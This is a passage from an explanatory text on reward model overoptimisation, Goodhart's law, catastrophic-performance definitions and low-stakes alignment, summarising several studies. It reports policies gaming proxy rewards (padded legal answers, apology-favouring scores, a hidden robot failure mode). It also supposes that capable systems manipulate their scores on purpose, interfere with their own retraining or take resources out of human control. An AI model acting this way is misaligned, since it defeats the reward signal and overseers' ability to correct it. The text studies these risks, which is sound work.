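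Tests on two open reward models were somewhat reassuring. Their scores looked mostly light-tailed, though one model's result on random text was ambiguous. An automated search for high-scoring text didn't find a shortcut either. Using the best text it found 1% of the time would raise the mean reward by about 0.02, at a divergence of more than 13. But Kwa and colleagues think real errors probably depend on the true reward, and conclude that the penalty alone cannot explain why training on imperfect rewards has worked as well as it has.

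### Measuring overoptimisation

Overoptimisation means optimising a learned score past the point where the true results start to get worse. Having people rate a model's replies at every stage would be expensive, so in 2022 Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies, most of which they used to train smaller proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

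The gold score rose at first and later fell, although the proxy score was still rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model, these formulas fitted the gold scores:

- best-of-n sampling: d × (α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d × (α − β ln d)

Here α and β are constants that depend on the proxy, and β is not the penalty weight above. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for n up to 1,000, then found that its predictions held for n up to 60,000.

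Larger proxies led to a smaller decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies predicted the labels barely better than chance. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early. At any divergence, the gold score was no higher with the penalty than without it, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings.

They also found weak evidence that proxies with the same validation loss withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size and amount of data. The average loss may therefore be a fair way to rank similarly trained reward models, even though it doesn't show how far it is safe to optimise against any of them. The gold model is only a stand-in for people, so the experiment leaves out any harm that results when the labels themselves differ from what people want.

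Developers can collect fresh comparisons as the policy changes and retrain the reward model. If the constants stay the same in every round, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts that splitting the same total distance into k rounds raises the final gold score by βd ln k. Going from one round to two adds 0.69βd, and going from two to four adds the same amount again. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also describes retraining as a way to slow overoptimisation with diminishing gains.

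Methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods when GPT-4 judges quality. A quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the evidence for the exact formula is weak.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a developer should optimise with a given amount of data. They assume that the true rewards of replies are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the data contain M comparisons and a share p of all replies suits a given prompt, they prove that the mean gain in true reward is at most

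σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the allowed KL divergence. Once K exceeds the logarithm, increasing it further cannot raise this limit. Doubling the data therefore justifies increasing K by only about 0.69. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit that the data set on the gain by just 37%.

Aouad and colleagues' experiments, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, covered the same range. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the highest gold score, a curve based on ln M explained 99.0%, and a straight line in M explained 57.1%. The researchers used the gold scores to locate the peak, so a developer could not find it in the same way.

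Their theory also explains why the true reward levels off, but not why it falls. To show that a policy can come close to the limit, they use a learned reward equal to the expected true reward given the data. Maximising this learned reward cannot make the expected result worse. The score of 2 for action b is not this kind of estimate.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to replies containing apologies. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model's proxy reward rose during training while its accuracy on 320 held-out examples fell by 43 percentage points. Its answers were 86 words longer and had more citations and legal jargon. In *CriticHack* (2026), a visual reward model guided the training of a robot policy. The task success rate rose, but one specific kind of failure became more common, which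 a developer who checked only the success rate would have missed.

### Goodhart's law

Overoptimisation is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The economist Charles Goodhart described the problem in 1975 in writing about monetary policy. Gao and colleagues explain their curves using a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant.

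Random noise is the mildest cause. If a score is the true reward plus independent noise, the replies with the highest scores are partly good and partly lucky. When both parts are normally distributed, the share of a reply's score advantage that is real is

variance of the true reward / (variance of the true reward + variance of the noise).

If reply quality has a variance of 4 and the reward model's error has a variance of 1, a reply that scores 5 points above average is, on average, 4 points better than the average reply. Noise of this kind makes the gains smaller than they look, but replies with higher scores are still better on average, so the noise can't explain why the gold score fell.

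Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extreme outputs. For example, longer replies might always be better in the training data, so the reward model learns to favour length. Optimisation then produces replies far longer than any in the data, and at those lengths the pattern no longer holds. The researchers had seen policies give very long answers to questions that needed short ones.

A feature can also correlate with quality without causing it. Informative replies tend to be long, but padding a reply does not make it more informative. A capable enough policy might manipulate its score on purpose. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that their formulas might not hold for models that could.

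### A bad objective and a good one that training misses

When a trained system behaves badly, the developer may have chosen the wrong objective, or training may have failed to reach a good one. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that researchers too often assume that a trained model does what its objective rewards. They divide the difference between a model's expected loss and the lowest possible one into three parts:

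- Approximation error arises because the network cannot represent the best solution.
- Estimation error arises because the training data are only a sample of the inputs the model will meet.
- Optimisation error arises because training does not find the parameters with the lowest training loss.

Suppose the lowest possible loss is 0.10, the best a given network could achieve is 0.13, and the version that fits the training data best has a loss of 0.18 on new inputs. If the network that training produces has a loss of 0.20, the three errors are the differences between successive losses, which are 0.03, 0.05 and 0.02. Maier and colleagues state that none of the three can be negative, but the optimisation error can be, because a network whose training is stopped early may do better on new inputs than the one that fits the training data best.

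None of these errors measures whether the objective was good. A network with an expected loss of exactly 0.10 could still be useless if the loss measured the wrong thing. Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can write a formula for everything people want.

In training with a reward model, the same mistake can count both as a failure to meet a good objective and as a wrong objective. The reward model had a reasonable objective, predicting people's choices, but failed to meet it on b because b was so rare in the data. The policy is then trained to maximise the learned reward, and it does so perfectly even though that reward is the wrong objective. A policy that had failed to maximise the learned reward and kept picking a would have served users better.

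Maier and colleagues conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimisation. They rely on theorems about the gap between the proxy and the goal, which show that optimisation remains useful if the gap has a lighter tail than the goal but can become useless or harmful if the gap's tail is heavier. They consider harm a plausible default for general-purpose AI, and fear that people could lose control of such systems, because nobody can locate the turning point in advance.

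The theorems cover only particular families of distributions, and Kwa and colleagues found mostly light-tailed scores in their tests. Developers can also have people rate new outputs during training and stop when the ratings fall. But this works only if raters can recognise the harm while it is still reversible.

### When a bad result is catastrophic

Regret measures how far a result falls short of the best possible one. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, point out that measures of this kind cannot separate helpful results from harmful ones. For example, a policy that earns 90 when the best would earn 100 has a regret of 10, the same as the policy that always picks b. They note that Fluri and colleagues divide regret by the gap between the best and worst possible results, which gives 10/10 = 1, the maximum, for the two-action example. But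 the worst possible result is what a malicious agent would aim for, and the usual concern is an agent that causes harm while pursuing something else.

Marklund and colleagues therefore use two other reference points. The baseline value is the value people would get without the agent. The orthogonal value is the value of a course of events that is independent of people's preferences and has the simplest possible description. Performance V is η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if

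V ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value.

If the baseline is 0 and the orthogonal value is −10, always picking b is 0.9-catastrophic, but the policy that earns 90 is not catastrophic.

On a 48-by-48 grid where a person has been moving towards a place they like, the calculated baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so an agent that brings the value down to 3.9 has undone half the benefit. If players had built a city in the computer game Minecraft, a typical orthogonal result would be a world of random blocks instead.

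This definition also uses an average, since it applies to expected performance over everything the designer is unsure about, including the agent's policy. On the grid, an agent design with a 99% chance of a value of 8 and a 1% chance of destroying everything, for a value of 0, has an expected value of 7.92. That is above the baseline, so the design is not catastrophic by this definition.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), by the same researchers, studies highly capable agents whose reward depends only on outcomes. It proves that a proxy reward must contain at least D/p bits of information about the true reward to have acceptable expected results. The term p is the highest expected chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome, and D grows as the results of pursuing an unrelated reward get worse.

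If p is one in a million, the safety threshold is 0.5 and an unrelated reward leads to a value of about 0.01, the minimum is 2.3 million bits, or roughly 290 kilobytes. That would not be hard to supply, but Marklund and colleagues expect the real figure to be prohibitive because specifying a single safe outcome might take terabytes. Their main theorem assumes that knowing the reward of one outcome doesn't help predict the reward of another. An extension allows an agent to generalise within known clusters of similar outcomes, but not between clusters.

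They also prove that limited optimisation can help. For any amount of information above zero, there is a proxy that improves on an uninformed policy if the agent stays close enough to that policy. The theorem does not show that training on human comparisons would find such a proxy.

### When no single decision matters much

Good average performance is enough in some settings, even if the policy sometimes picks b. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues in *Low stakes alignment* that developers can concentrate on finding a good objective when any small number of decisions matters very little. The system may do badly on new kinds of input, but the developers keep retraining it on the decisions it faces, so it adapts before the harm adds up.

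In the formal version, the system makes T decisions, a single decision can change the total value by at most ρ, and retraining takes effect after k decisions. The aim is to keep the total shortfall, compared with a system that always acts as people want, within a constant multiple of

ρ × k × √T.

With ρ = 1 and k = 10, this limit is 1,000 for 10,000 decisions and 10,000 for a million. The shortfall per decision falls from 0.1 to 0.01 because √T grows more slowly than T. The argument adds up the shortfall each decision causes if the system acts well from then on. This makes the problem a standard one in online learning. For convex losses, stochastic gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, is known to keep the total within such a limit. Neural networks do not have convex losses, and Christiano offers only informal reasons to expect similar behaviour from them.

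Suppose b is an annoying reply that adds 10 to the loss each time, and people notice it and retrain the system after 100 decisions. The total loss is 1,000, or 0.001 per decision over a million decisions. If b instead means deleting a hospital's only copy of its records, ρ is enormous and the limit is no longer useful. The argument also fails if the system can interfere with its own retraining or take resources out of human control.

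Retraining also depends on raters recognising that b is bad. If b is a persuasive but false reply that raters like, new comparisons will keep its score high. Some decisions have effects that nobody can judge for years. Christiano adds that disaster is possible even when the stakes are low, since a situation can get worse through thousands of small changes that people do not understand.

### The loss as a training tool

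Some researchers think we shouldn't judge an objective by how well it matches what people want, which is the test used above. In their view, a loss is a tool for changing a network's parameters, and it doesn't have to express anyone's goals. They would ask a developer what the network should learn to do, and why training with this loss should produce that. For example, a developer who wants a model to write good novels might begin by training it to predict the next word of existing ones, because this could teach the model much of what it needs.

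Earlier results give this view some support. Training with focal loss often improves a classifier's calibration, even though a low focal loss is not itself the goal. In the chest X-ray comparisons, applying the costs of errors after training gave a lower cost-weighted loss than including them in the training loss.

Developers who treat the loss as a tool still need to check which behaviour it rewards. Training tends to reinforce behaviour that scores well and correct behaviour that scores poorly. As long as the learned reward is higher for b than for a, more training will make b more likely, whatever the developer hoped the policy would learn.
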